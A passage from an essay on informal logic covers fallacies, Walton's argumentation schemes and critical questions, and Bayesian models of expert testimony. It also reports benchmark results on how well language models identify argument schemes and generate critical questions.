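So some slippery slopes are real, because accepting a borderline case moves the boundary of the category and makes the next case easier to accept. However, the experiment used small groups of students applying a made-up rule, so it can't show how often this happens in courts or parliaments.

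A slippery slope can also be real without anyone changing their mind. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that some voters might want no identity cards at all, but still prefer compulsory cards to a costly voluntary scheme. Once a voluntary scheme exists, those voters will support making it compulsory.

It is less clear how suspicious people should be of slippery slope arguments in general. Walton called them "rarely outright fallacious" in his 1992 book, according to van der Burg's review. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, agrees that some are cogent but would avoid them in moral and political debate, because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making change frightening. His advice may be prudent for debaters, but it doesn't help people judge an argument that someone has already made.

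### Personal attacks

How convincing a slippery slope argument seems also depends on who makes it, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025). Personal attacks, or *ad hominem* arguments, are based on facts about the speaker. In its reasonable form, the scheme uses a fact about someone's character, interests or conduct to conclude that their argument deserves less credit.

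In one of Walton's examples, a mother who smokes a pack a day tells her child not to smoke. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) defends the child who doubts her. The child has grounds to wonder whether she is sincere, since she hasn't given up despite supposedly strong reasons against smoking. She might answer that nicotine is addictive and that she has tried to stop. But it would be a fallacy for the child to conclude that smoking must be safe, because the medical evidence is the same whether or not the mother smokes.

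Whether a personal attack is a fallacy depends on whether the claim rests on the speaker's word. A witness asks the jury to believe him, so a lawyer can fairly point out that he shares an interest with the defendant. But a mathematician's character is irrelevant to whether her published proof works, because she isn't asking anyone to take her word for it.

Many arguments fall somewhere in between. Boudry and colleagues discuss the psychologist Daryl Bem, who published experiments that supposedly demonstrated psychic powers. Sceptics distrusted the results before looking closely because Bem was known to be sympathetic to the paranormal. Even with published data, readers have to trust that a researcher followed the described procedure and left nothing out. Later attempts to replicate the results failed, and critics found serious flaws in the methods. The failed replications were a much better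 reason to reject Bem's work than his sympathies, which were a good reason to check it.

### Appeals to popular opinion

Walton, Reed and Macagno's catalogue also includes a scheme for argument from popular opinion. If people generally accept a claim, that is some reason to accept it. The scheme's critical questions are what evidence there is that people accept the claim, and whether there is good reason to doubt it anyway.

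The most useful question about an appeal to popularity is whether so many people would be likely to believe the claim if it were false. If everyone in a seaside village says that the north end of the beach is dangerous for swimming, a visitor would be sensible to believe them, since they have had years to watch swimmers get into trouble. If they all say that a meteorite formed the bay, it would be a fallacy to treat their agreement as proof. Their agreement is very weak evidence in this case, because they can't have seen it happen and may all have heard the story from the same person.

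People can also mislabel an argument from another scheme as an appeal to popularity. Boudry and colleagues note that people who deny climate change make this accusation of *ad populum* when someone mentions the consensus of expert panels. Citing that consensus is an appeal to expert opinion, and the number of experts who agree is relevant to it.

### Fallacies as broken rules of discussion

The main rival to Walton's theory is pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam. It starts from an ideal called a critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by reasonable means. A fallacy is a move that breaks one of the discussion's rules and so hinders a resolution. For example, neither party may stop the other from expressing a view or a doubt, and anyone who puts forward a view must defend it if asked. A personal attack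 that aims to silence an opponent breaks the first of these rules. Another rule requires the parties to use suitable schemes and apply them correctly, and a bad slippery slope or appeal to popularity breaks that one.

The two theories often agree, since Walton also counts serious breaches of procedure as fallacies, but they disagree about people who reason alone. Suppose a man with a cold takes a homeopathic pill, feels better three days later and concludes that the pill cured him. He never mentions it to anyone. On Walton's theory, he has committed a fallacy, because he concluded that the pill cured him just because he recovered after taking it, without asking whether the cold would have cleared up anyway. Walton says explicitly that a single reasoner can commit a fallacy. In pragma-dialectics, the man hasn't committed one, because a fallacy is a move in a discussion and he hasn't discussed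 his conclusion with anyone.

If he then gives the same argument to a friend who doubts him, it can count as a fallacy in pragma-dialectics too, because he has applied a causal scheme incorrectly. It seems odd that his reasoning becomes fallacious only when he says it aloud. A pragma-dialectician could reply that private reasoning is a discussion with an imagined critic. But the critic would still need to know what counts as applying the scheme correctly, and critical questions are one way to find out.

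Another objection from Boudry and colleagues concerns televised debates between presidential candidates. The candidates are trying to win votes, and nobody expects them to resolve their disagreement. If the debate counts as a critical discussion, most of what they do is fallacious, including standing firm when they can't answer an objection. Otherwise, the rules don't apply to it. Pragma-dialecticians say that critical discussion is an ideal for measuring real arguments, not a description of them, but someone still has to decide which real arguments to measure against it.

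According to Hundleby (2024), in *The Douglas Walton Reader*, Walton was dissatisfied that pragma-dialectics defined fallacies as rule violations without independently justifying the rules. His own theory has a similar gap, because he derived his critical questions by comparing arguments he had already judged good or bad.

### The Fallacy Fork

Boudry and colleagues think that both theories face a dilemma, which they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy covers clearly bad arguments that hardly anyone uses, while a definition loose enough to fit what people really say also covers many reasonable arguments.

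They illustrate the dilemma with *post hoc* reasoning, which concludes that one event caused another because the other followed it. In the strict version, the arguer thinks that sequence alone proves causation, but even believers in homeopathy don't think their pills make the sun rise the next morning. In the loose version, the arguer thinks only that the first event plausibly caused the second. Many people argue like this, often rightly. For example, someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a wild mushroom should suspect the mushroom.

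The mushroom argument has the same pattern as the argument about the homeopathic pill, but background knowledge makes it more plausible. Mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea, whereas homeopathic remedies are so dilute that they have no plausible way of working, and colds get better without treatment. The stakes also matter, since it is sensible to avoid that kind of mushroom even if the evidence is thin. But if the woman was on a plane and knows that she gets airsick, the mushroom is a less likely cause. Because the pattern includes none of this, Boudry and colleagues conclude that the label "fallacy" is not useful and is often used to dismiss arguments unfairly.

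In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry worries that if a professor tells students to look for fallacies and they can't find any, they will lower their standards until they do. Telling other judges to find faults may have the same effect.

One reply from fallacy theorists and their allies is that real fallacies are common. Boudry reports that readers of a popular version of his argument were mostly incredulous at his claim that they are rare, and that the sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to "get out more". *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, an essay written against earlier doubters, defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is characteristically deceptive and occurs fairly often in real arguments. Neither side has settled the dispute by counting fallacies, which would be hard because the coders would first have to agree on what a fallacy is.

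A better reply is that a category can have clear cases even if its boundary is blurred. Boudry and colleagues accept this about pseudoscience. Nobody has found a neat test for it, but astrology is plainly pseudoscience and thermodynamics is not. They deny that the same is true of fallacies. Yet they call it a clear-cut fallacy to infer from a smoker's hypocrisy that smoking is safe, and object only that nobody would be so obtuse. If people do sometimes argue this way, they are committing that fallacy.

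Walton (2011), in *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, attributes much of the difference between a reasonable argument and a fallacy to how the arguer conducts the dialogue. This suggests a test that the fork doesn't rule out. When someone questions a personal attack, the test is whether the attacker explains why the fact about the speaker is relevant or refuses to answer and insists that it settles the issue. Boudry and colleagues recommend much the same procedure. They would ask a suspected offender what connects the personal fact to the claim, without the accusation of fallacy that usually comes first.

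Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, avoid the fork by not drawing a sharp line between weak arguments and fallacies. In their theory, arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content, and they use probability theory to measure how much each argument should change a person's beliefs. But this requires probabilities that may be unknown in an ordinary argument.

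The fork is a more serious problem for a checklist that flags arguments because they resemble a fallacy than for a scheme, which relies on critical questions rather than the argument's pattern to separate good arguments from bad ones.

### Errors that fit no scheme

Walton (2010) lists twelve traditional fallacies that schemes can help analyse, including the slippery slope, the personal attack and the appeal to popularity. He thinks other errors fit no particular scheme, including equivocation, begging the question, ambiguous grammar, changing the subject, and questions with a built-in assumption, such as "Have you stopped cheating?"

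One example of equivocation is the argument that evolution is only a theory, a theory is just a guess, and so evolution is just a guess. A judge can test it by giving "theory" one meaning throughout, which makes at least one premise false. If the word means a guess, the first premise is false, because biologists don't mean that when they talk about the theory of evolution. If it means a well-supported explanation, the second premise is false.

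Critical questions are a poor way to find a word that changes its meaning partway through an argument, because this can happen in any kind of argument, including an appeal to an expert, an analogy or a slippery slope. The checklist entry "Does each key word keep the same meaning?" applies to all of them, and the judge can often answer it using only the text and a knowledge of the language.

Some items on the leftover list are harder to check. Whether the argument about Fortesque and the old Etonians begged the question depends on how the speaker knew who was on the committee. Whether "Have you stopped cheating?" is unfair depends on whether the person has already admitted to cheating. A judge can use a checklist to know what to look for in these cases, but needs information from outside the text to decide.

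## Does answering every critical question make an argument good?

Suppose the woman puts all six critical questions about Pettifer to the chatbot and gets a good answer to each. Blair thinks the argument is then a good one if the answers show that nothing capable of defeating it applies. He writes in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* that she would then have no reason whatever to deny its conclusion. Godden and Walton think that even then, something the list doesn't cover could be wrong. Blair would probably accept this, since he also asks how anyone could tell when a list of critical questions is complete.

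### Why a common pattern should bind anyone

Walton took his schemes from arguments people actually use, but Blair points out that common use alone can't justify them. Gamblers, for example, often conclude after a run of reds that black is due, which is bad reasoning however common it is.

Blair's own justification starts from deduction, where someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion contradicts herself. Blair thinks rejecting the conclusion of a presumptive argument can involve a milder inconsistency. Someone who accepts the premises, grants that the scheme is good, knows of no exception and still denies that the conclusion is plausible must believe in an exception for which she has no evidence.

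This explains why someone who grants that a scheme is good should follow it, but not why she should grant that. Blair therefore thinks that each presumptive scheme needs its own justification. In one of his examples, a driver tells a police officer that he shouldn't get a speeding ticket, because other drivers were going a lot faster and didn't get one. This argument from analogy has some force because fairness requires treating similar cases alike. The officer can reply that the cases differ in a relevant way, because this driver is the one he caught.

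Appeals to experts need a different justification. An expert in a subject knows things about it, and nobody can know something false, so at least some of what she asserts is true. Blair admits this is a drastic oversimplification. An expert can assert more than she knows, so the strength of the scheme depends on how often experts are right. Mizrahi objected that writers on the scheme take experts' reliability for granted.

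In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer (2016) argues that Walton should have decided what arguments are for before designing schemes to serve that purpose. Lumer thinks the purpose is to lead people to justified beliefs, and by that standard he rejects 79 of the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the 2008 catalogue. Four of these are valid deductions with a false premise, and 18 need only simple additions, such as a missing premise. He sees no easy way to repair the other 57.

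These figures are one philosopher's classification, and they partly reflect his demand that a scheme state every premise its conclusion needs. Walton and his co-authors left some premises out to keep the schemes close to everyday speech, and turned some of those premises into critical questions. But Lumer shows that some needed premises appear in neither the schemes nor the questions. For example, the catalogue's scheme for argument from position to know covers cases like asking a local for directions. Its three critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, is honest and really made the claim. None of them is about how often honest people in a position to know are right.

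Lumer also objects to making an argument's quality depend on a dialogue, since a clever listener may question everything in an argument that a simple listener accepts without question. Godden and Walton have a reasonable answer. They require only that the arguer could answer the critical questions if asked, so a bad argument doesn't become good because a listener fails to question it.

On one account, schemes have authority because they mark out arguments that establish a presumption in normal circumstances, as long as nobody knows of a counter-example. That is a real standard, but whether a scheme meets it depends on what normally happens, and a collection of examples is weak evidence of that. *Argument schemes*, which extends the pragma-dialectical approach, treats schemes and the ways of testing them as starting points that the parties agree on when they open a discussion. Such an agreement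 can bind the people who made it, but it doesn't ensure that the test is a good one, since two believers in homeopathy could agree on a test that every homeopathic pill would pass.

### Who decides when the list is finished

A list of critical questions can miss something important. The one for argument from popular opinion has no question about whether the people who accept the claim made up their minds independently. Suppose each of 101 villagers has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no matter. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, by a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 100 of them just repeat what the other one says, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A judge looking for reasons to doubt the claim might think of this, but would have to do so unprompted.

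*Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) finds more basic omissions. A presumptive argument always has possible exceptions, so every scheme should include a question about information that would defeat the argument. Some schemes in Walton's 1996 book have no such question, and his 2006 book has very few. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of reliability: whether judges agree with each other and whether they are right. A shared list should make judges agree more often because it directs them to the same issues, but they can all be wrong if it leaves out something important.

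A list of critical questions can be complete if the questions are general enough. Any objection to an argument must concern its premises, the step from them to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself, so three questions cover every objection. Are the premises true? Does the step hold in this case, or is the case an exception? Does any other known fact count against the conclusion? If the judge finds new facts about the two drugs when answering the third question, the judge can add them to the premises and start again.

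This list leaves nothing out, but it helps the woman much less. If it hasn't occurred to her that a drug company might be paying Pettifer, Walton's trustworthiness question might make her think of it, but asking whether the step holds probably won't. So the specific questions are better for finding common faults, and the general ones are a useful check afterwards for anything unusual.

Godden and Walton accept that the critical questions specific to a scheme are incomplete. They say these questions cover typical ways for an argument of that kind to fail, and that a defeasible argument stays open to further questions until the dialogue closes. Questioning on a particular point ends when one side can't meet its burden of proof, which can happen before anyone has raised the objection that matters.

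### How much support is left

Suppose Pettifer ran a trial with 24 volunteers. A trial with 240 would have been better evidence, but the scheme's conclusion would be the same, that A is plausible. Lumer notes that the wording of this conclusion varies within the catalogue, sometimes stating that A is true and sometimes that A may plausibly be taken to be true.

Lumer argues that people often need to know how certain a conclusion is, for example when deciding whether to take precautions against a fire. The woman similarly needs to know how likely it is that Pettifer is right. If the two drugs could kill her in combination, even a 10% chance would be a reason not to take them together. A 10% chance might not be reason enough if the worst likely result is a headache and she badly needs the antifungal.

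*Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* grants that a judge can call an argument "middling good" when it does well on some critical questions and badly on others. But the method has no rule for combining the answers. One expert might have excellent data but undeclared fees, while another is independent but has only a handful of cases. Each expert's argument gets one bad answer, and the scheme doesn't rank the two.

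The same paper identifies an inconsistency in Walton's lists. If an argument that fits a scheme gives its conclusion some support, we shouldn't need to ask whether its premises are enough to support that conclusion. Yet about a third of the schemes in his 1996 and 2006 books include a question like that. Some of his schemes therefore seem to guarantee a degree of support, while others only identify the type of argument, and whether it has any force depends on the answers to the critical questions.

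Robert Pinto doubted that schemes have any force of their own, and he gave the example of a gold ring. An argument from sign may be enough to satisfy a customer in a shop that the ring is gold. A court hearing an insurance claim about the same ring would want an expert's opinion. The argument fits its scheme equally well in both places, but it establishes a presumption only in the shop.

One reply is that a sale and a trial are different kinds of dialogue with different standards. The judge would then need an index of which schemes have force in which dialogues, and nobody has written one. Even an index would not be enough, because some arguments from sign are stronger than some appeals to experts. The paper concludes that judges would have to assess how strong a presumption each argument creates. Its preferred remedy is to treat every scheme as neutral, so that an argument does not support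 its conclusion merely by fitting a scheme.

Godden and Walton reply to Pinto that his reasoning would also rule out valid deductive forms as standards. A valid argument can still be useless because it has a false premise or begs the question. This is a good answer to the claim that a standard can't have bad instances, but it doesn't help with the problem of degree. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a valid deduction, whereas in an appeal to an expert they support it to some extent, and the scheme doesn't specify how much. Godden and Walton leave that to the end of the dialogue, when someone weighs all the evidence on both sides.

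### One argument, several schemes

Which critical questions a judge asks also depends on which scheme she thinks the argument fits. The appeal to Pettifer can fit at least three:

| Scheme | How the argument reads | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Pettifer is an expert and asserts A | Six, including other experts' views and her evidence |
| Position to know | Pettifer is in a position to know and asserts A | Three, on her position, her honesty and whether she said it |
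| Sign | Pettifer's assertion is a sign that A is true | Two, on the strength of the correlation and other explanations |

A judge who uses the second scheme may never ask what other pharmacologists think. A judge who uses the third may find the undeclared fees faster than one who uses either of the others, because she is looking for another explanation for Pettifer's statement.

Blair raises a similar problem about how general a scheme should be. In another version of his knee example, June tells him to take the ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it. Her argument could fit a scheme about doctors, patients and treatments, or a broader one about any authority who recommends an action to solve a problem. A question about contraindications belongs naturally with the first scheme but could easily be missing from the second. Blair also asks whether Walton's argument from sign is just an argument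 from effect to cause, in which case two of the catalogue's entries may belong together.

Other theorists classify arguments differently. Pragma-dialectics has only three main schemes, based on signs, comparisons and causes. Godden and Walton describe a proposal by Katzav and Reed to sort arguments by the relation between the fact in the premises and the fact in the conclusion, such as cause and effect or sameness of meaning.

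Godden and Walton see no conflict here. They agree with Blair that classification systems serve different purposes, so none is the correct one. This seems right for teaching or research, but it is less satisfactory when two judges with the same purpose choose different schemes and reach different verdicts on one argument. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, argues that tying the questions to the schemes harms research on schemes. Separating them might also help judges, because they could ask any relevant question without first agreeing on the kind of argument.

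### Turning the questions into probabilities

Lumer would rebuild the schemes with probabilities. His version of the expert-opinion scheme adds a premise about how often experts' claims in their own subject are true. If the figure is 95%, the conclusion is that the expert's claim has a probability of 0.95. He also adds the premise that the listener has no better information about the matter.

Walton argued in 1996 that this approach fails when sources disagree. If one reliable source says A and another says A is false, each claim would get a probability of 0.95, but the two must add up to 1. Lumer answers that the second source is new information, so the first calculation no longer applies. He adds that Walton's own position-to-know scheme has the same problem, since it would support both A and its denial. Lumer's answer is fair, but it only shows that the listener should discard the old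 figure.

Bayes' rule supplies a new one. It gives the probability that a claim is true after some evidence has come in, and Hahn and Oaksford's theory applies it to arguments by treating the premises as evidence for the conclusion. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength (2006)* makes the general case for this use of probability and responds to supposed weaknesses. For an expert who asserts A, the rule is:

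P(A given the assertion) = P(A) × t ÷ [P(A) × t + P(not A) × f]

P(A) is the prior probability of A, before the expert speaks. She would assert A with probability t if it were true and with probability f if it were false.

Suppose the woman starts with a prior of 0.5 and thinks that Pettifer would assert A with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Then the probability of A rises to

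0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

Given 100 claims like this one, 50 true and 50 false, Pettifer would assert 45 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones, so 45 of her 60 assertions would be true.

Now suppose she takes undeclared fees from the maker of a rival antifungal, and would assert A with probability 0.8 even if it were false. She would assert 40 of the 50 false claims, so only 45 of her 85 assertions would be true. Her assertion therefore raises the probability of A only from 0.5 to about 0.53.

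The strength of the argument depends on the ratio of t to f, which was 3 for the honest Pettifer and is 1.125 for the paid one. If t and f were equal, her assertion would not change the probability of A. A conclusion can therefore be very probable even though the argument for it is worthless. If the woman was already 95% sure of A and then learned that an expert who agrees with everything also agrees with A, she should still be 95% sure.

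Each critical question now points to something in the calculation:

| Critical question | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Expertise | t and f move closer together, because she is worse at telling true claims from false ones |
| Field | t and f may become almost equal |
| Opinion | The evidence is a different statement, which has its own t and f |
| Trustworthiness | f rises, if she has a motive to assert A anyway |
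| Consistency | Other experts' statements enter as further evidence |
| Backup evidence | t and f move closer together, because she may be guessing |

The consistency question also shows what happens when experts disagree. Suppose a second pharmacologist is exactly as reliable as the honest Pettifer, and each of them must either assert or deny A. The second one would deny A with a probability of 0.1 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. If Pettifer asserts A and he denies it, with neither influencing the other, the probability of A is

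0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.045 ÷ 0.150 = 0.30.

The experts are equally good, but the denial counts for more because experts like these rarely deny a true claim and often assert a false one. If the second expert had independently agreed with Pettifer, the probability would have risen to 0.90, but if he had only repeated what she told him, it would have stayed at 0.75. Walton's consistency question doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agreement.

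The model also provides an answer to the objection about authority. Suppose someone gives A and its denial a probability of 0.75 each. She should then consider it fair to pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, and 75 cents for another worth a dollar if A is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.50 to win one dollar, whether or not A is true. Following the rules of probability prevents such losses. But the rules require only that her probabilities be consistent with each other, so someone with absurd priors can still satisfy them.

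Individuation also becomes less of a problem. Whether the judge calls Pettifer's assertion an expert opinion or a sign, the same numbers give the same result. Completeness is harder, because a model contains only the possibilities that someone thought to include. The model can still partly allow for the rest, since even experts with no known fault sometimes assert false claims, and f can cover those errors without anyone listing their causes.

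### How people judge experts

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, turned the scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows showing which depend on which. Expertise and trustworthiness are central to it. A network like this can also handle sub-questions. For example, learning that Pettifer has a doctorate makes it more likely that she is competent, which makes A more likely. But if the woman already knows how competent Pettifer is, learning about the doctorate doesn't change how likely A is.

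In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after reading that an expert supported it. Harris and colleagues found the ratings "broadly consistent" with the model's predictions. This fits the results of the slippery slope experiments. So people seem able to consider an expert's competence and honesty together without doing explicit arithmetic.

The experiments are good evidence that the model resembles the way people judge experts, but not that people judge experts well. If readers trust a confident professor too much, a model that uses their assumptions will also give his claims too much weight. Testing people's judgment requires research on which experts turn out to be right. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument (2022)* makes a start by revising Walton's expert questions based on studies of reliability and then putting them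 into a Bayesian network.

### Where the numbers come from

A judge can use a scheme without any numbers, whereas Bayes' rule needs at least three for a single expert. The woman has no record of how often Pettifer asserts false claims, and her prior for an interaction between two drugs she knows little about may be close to a guess. The prior makes a big difference:

| Prior probability of A | After the honest Pettifer asserts A | After the paid Pettifer asserts A |
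|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Someone with a prior of 0.8 should be more confident in A after hearing the paid expert than someone with a prior of 0.5 should be after hearing the honest one. Two people can therefore agree about Pettifer and still disagree about A. They would still agree that the honest Pettifer's word is much stronger evidence than the paid one's at every prior, as the table shows.

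Walton's side can answer that presumptive reasoning is meant for cases like this. As Blair summarises the theory, presumptions come into play when people lack firm evidence or knowledge. A figure of 0.75 might give the woman a false sense of precision, whereas "plausible, unless something turns up" accurately describes what she knows. Lumer replies that people can estimate the frequencies, or use ordinary phrases like "rather likely". The woman can also try several numbers. With a prior of 0.5 and t at 0.9, the probability of A falls from 0.82 to 0.69 as f rises from 0.2 to 0.4. She doesn't need to know which figure is right if she would avoid the combination at any probability above 0.1.

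Walton's better answer is that how we should assess a defeasible argument depends on context, and people bring in the relevant context through dialogue. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, points out that authors and readers can use critical questions without a dialogue, but someone still has to ask them. The trustworthiness question gives the woman a reason to look for Pettifer's fees. Bayes' rule only determines how much the fees should lower her confidence once she knows about them.

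## How machines identify a scheme and write its critical questions

To ask critical questions about an argument, a program has to identify the argument's scheme and then adapt the scheme's general questions to the argument. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) gives an example of argument from expert opinion, taken from a debate on the website Kialo about whether people had a right not to wear a mask in public during the pandemic: "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO." Here the expert E is the World Health Organization, and the statement A is that masks reduce transmission. Once a program has identified E and A, it can turn the general question "Does E have evidence for A?" into "What evidence does the WHO have that masks reduce transmission?"

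The comment leaves out its conclusion about the right to refuse a mask. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. About half of the 686 Kialo arguments in the study are enthymemes, so a program often has to infer the missing part from the topic of the debate.

### Why a wrong scheme leads to the wrong questions

Models often mistake an argument from expert opinion for an argument from consequences, which supports or opposes an action because of its results. The mistake is understandable here, because the comment also suggests that people should wear masks since this has a good result. But the two schemes lead to different questions. The general questions below shorten the wording of Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, who adapted them from Walton, Reed and Macagno's catalogue:

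| Scheme | General question | Question about the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | What exactly did the expert assert? | What exactly did the WHO say about masks? |
| Expert opinion | Do other experts agree? | Do other health authorities agree with the WHO? |
| Expert opinion | Is there evidence behind the assertion? | What evidence does the WHO have? |
| Consequences | Are the consequences likely? | Would transmission fall if people had to wear masks in public? |
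| Consequences | Are there other consequences? | What else would happen if people had to wear masks? |
| Consequences | Are they really good or bad? | Is it good to reduce transmission? |

The first two questions about consequences are worth asking before making masks compulsory, though hardly anyone would dispute the answer to the third. But none of them is about the source, so a program using the consequences list would have no question to reveal that the commenter had misremembered the WHO's advice or that a chatbot had invented it.

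*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the decisions of AI agents easier to audit, presents the ready-made list of critical questions as a great practical advantage: "once the scheme is identified, the cross-examination comes pre-written". That is true, but everything afterwards then depends on identifying the scheme correctly.

### How well models identify schemes

Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model had to assign the Kialo arguments to seven schemes: consequences, example, values, cause to effect, expert opinion, alternatives and analogy. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each scheme, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one.

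| Arguments | Number of schemes | Best macro F1 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kialo, all | 7 | 0.65 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kialo, enthymemes only | 7 | 0.62 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kialo, four schemes only | 4 | 0.72 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 1.00 | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Claude's accuracy on the full set of Kialo arguments was also 65%, so about one argument in three would get the wrong list of questions. A program that labelled every argument "consequences", the most common scheme, would be right 25% of the time.

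The perfect scores on machine-written arguments are less impressive than they look, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those arguments to fit particular schemes and the wording often reveals which scheme was used. In one argument, for example, the statement that a named doctor is an expert in neuroscience is labelled "major premise". A chatbot answering an ordinary question doesn't label its premises, so the Kialo scores are probably a better guide to how well a classifier would do on chatbot answers, even though people wrote the Kialo comments.

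Models had the most trouble with the cause to effect scheme, probably because other schemes contain causal claims too. Claude's score on all the Kialo arguments rose from 0.56 to 0.61 when the prompt included two examples of each scheme, and to 0.65 when it also included short descriptions written by ChatGPT. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly didn't help, and without examples it lowered Claude's score by up to 8 points.

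People find the task hard too. The annotators who labelled the Kialo arguments reached only moderate agreement, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that long lists of schemes often lead to low agreement. Theorists also disagree about how to divide the schemes. So some of the models' apparent errors may be answers another competent annotator would have given.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026) is a broader test that gives a similar impression. It ran eleven models on 46 tasks, and one group of five tasks includes scheme classification and fallacy detection. GPT-4.1 did best on this group, with an average F1 of 0.56, which fell to 0.47 when it was prompted to think step by step. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 probably do better, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the Kialo arguments.

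### A decision tree made for people

In 2021 Jacky Visser and colleagues, including Walton, published the Argument Scheme Key, a decision tree that leads human annotators to a scheme through a series of choices between two options. Annotators who use such trees agree more often. Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, tested whether the key would help models too. They kept only the three choices needed to tell four schemes apart:

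1. If the conclusion is about a course of action, the scheme is argument from consequences. Otherwise, go to 2.
2. If the argument explicitly mentions values, the scheme is argument from values. Otherwise, go to 3.
3. If the argument relies on a causal relation, the scheme is cause to effect. Otherwise, it is argument from example.

Their arguments came from Kialo and from the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. GPT-4o-mini either chose between all four schemes at once or worked through the tree. The researchers ran the same comparison with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained on labelled arguments. The macro F1 scores were:

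| Model and arguments | All schemes at once | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Kialo | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| BERT, Kialo | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TV debate | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| BERT, TV debate | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Using the tree lowered every score, though the test had only ten arguments per scheme from each source, so small differences mean little. Of the 40 Kialo arguments, BERT got about 29 right without the tree and 27 with it, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 26 to 18. That larger drop came even though the test should have favoured the tree, since the annotators had used the full key to label both sets of arguments.

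The tree shows where a model goes wrong. Its first question is whether an argument's conclusion is about a course of action, and GPT-4o-mini answered correctly for only three of the ten Kialo arguments from consequences. When it chose between all four schemes at once, it identified all ten, but also put about seven other arguments in that category. Unstated conclusions may explain the errors on the first question. If someone in a debate about abolishing the death penalty says that it harms the victims' families, the comment doesn't mention any action, but in context it is clearly a reason for abolition. A model that takes the first question literally will answer it wrongly for such comments, and no later choice in the tree can correct the mistake.

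Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also wrote the key's steps into their prompts and found no meaningful improvement. The key may work for people because it makes them consider features they would otherwise overlook, but these models did better when they could compare the whole argument with each scheme.

### Filling in the questions

Once a scheme has been identified, writing its critical questions can be almost mechanical. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) started from debate passages whose schemes human annotators had already identified. In one passage, Trump says that people are pouring into the country and Americans are losing their jobs. The scheme is cause to effect, and its template has gaps for the cause and the effect. Filling them in gives questions about how strong the link is between people arriving and Americans losing jobs, and about whether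 other factors might interfere.

Two annotators who filled in the gaps by hand agreed closely on the text, but inserting it often produced ungrammatical questions. The researchers had to edit 39% of the questions and threw out ten that were meaningless.

They also asked two language models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, to write critical questions about the same passages without any schemes. Only 28% of the 495 questions were relevant to the passage and valid as criticisms of an argument in it. Some of the others brought in new topics, criticised claims the speaker hadn't made, or were so general that they would fit any text.

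Models often raised valid questions that aren't in Walton's lists. Of 207 model questions that were valid criticisms of an argument, only 52 matched a question from the argument's scheme. About 16% were about what a term meant, and none of the scheme questions were. Questions about meaning are a useful addition because asking for a definition is a good way to catch equivocation, a fallacy that fits no particular scheme.

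### Five thousand labelled questions

In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), the same researchers then built a much larger test from 220 passages, taken from the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit discussions of them, the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze* and an online consultation about airline rules. Walton's templates and the model Llama 3 70B supplied 4,976 critical questions about these passages. Journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation decided whether each question could undermine an argument in its passage, and gave it one of three labels.

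In one *Moral Maze* passage, a speaker argues that a form of capitalism wasn't producing enough surplus in the developed world, so money didn't flow into industry there. Questions about it illustrate the labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the passage | What evidence is there that the surplus was too small? |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but the answer is unlikely to challenge an argument | How does the speaker define "the developed world"? |
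| Invalid | The question can't challenge any argument in the passage | Does the argument support socialist policies? |

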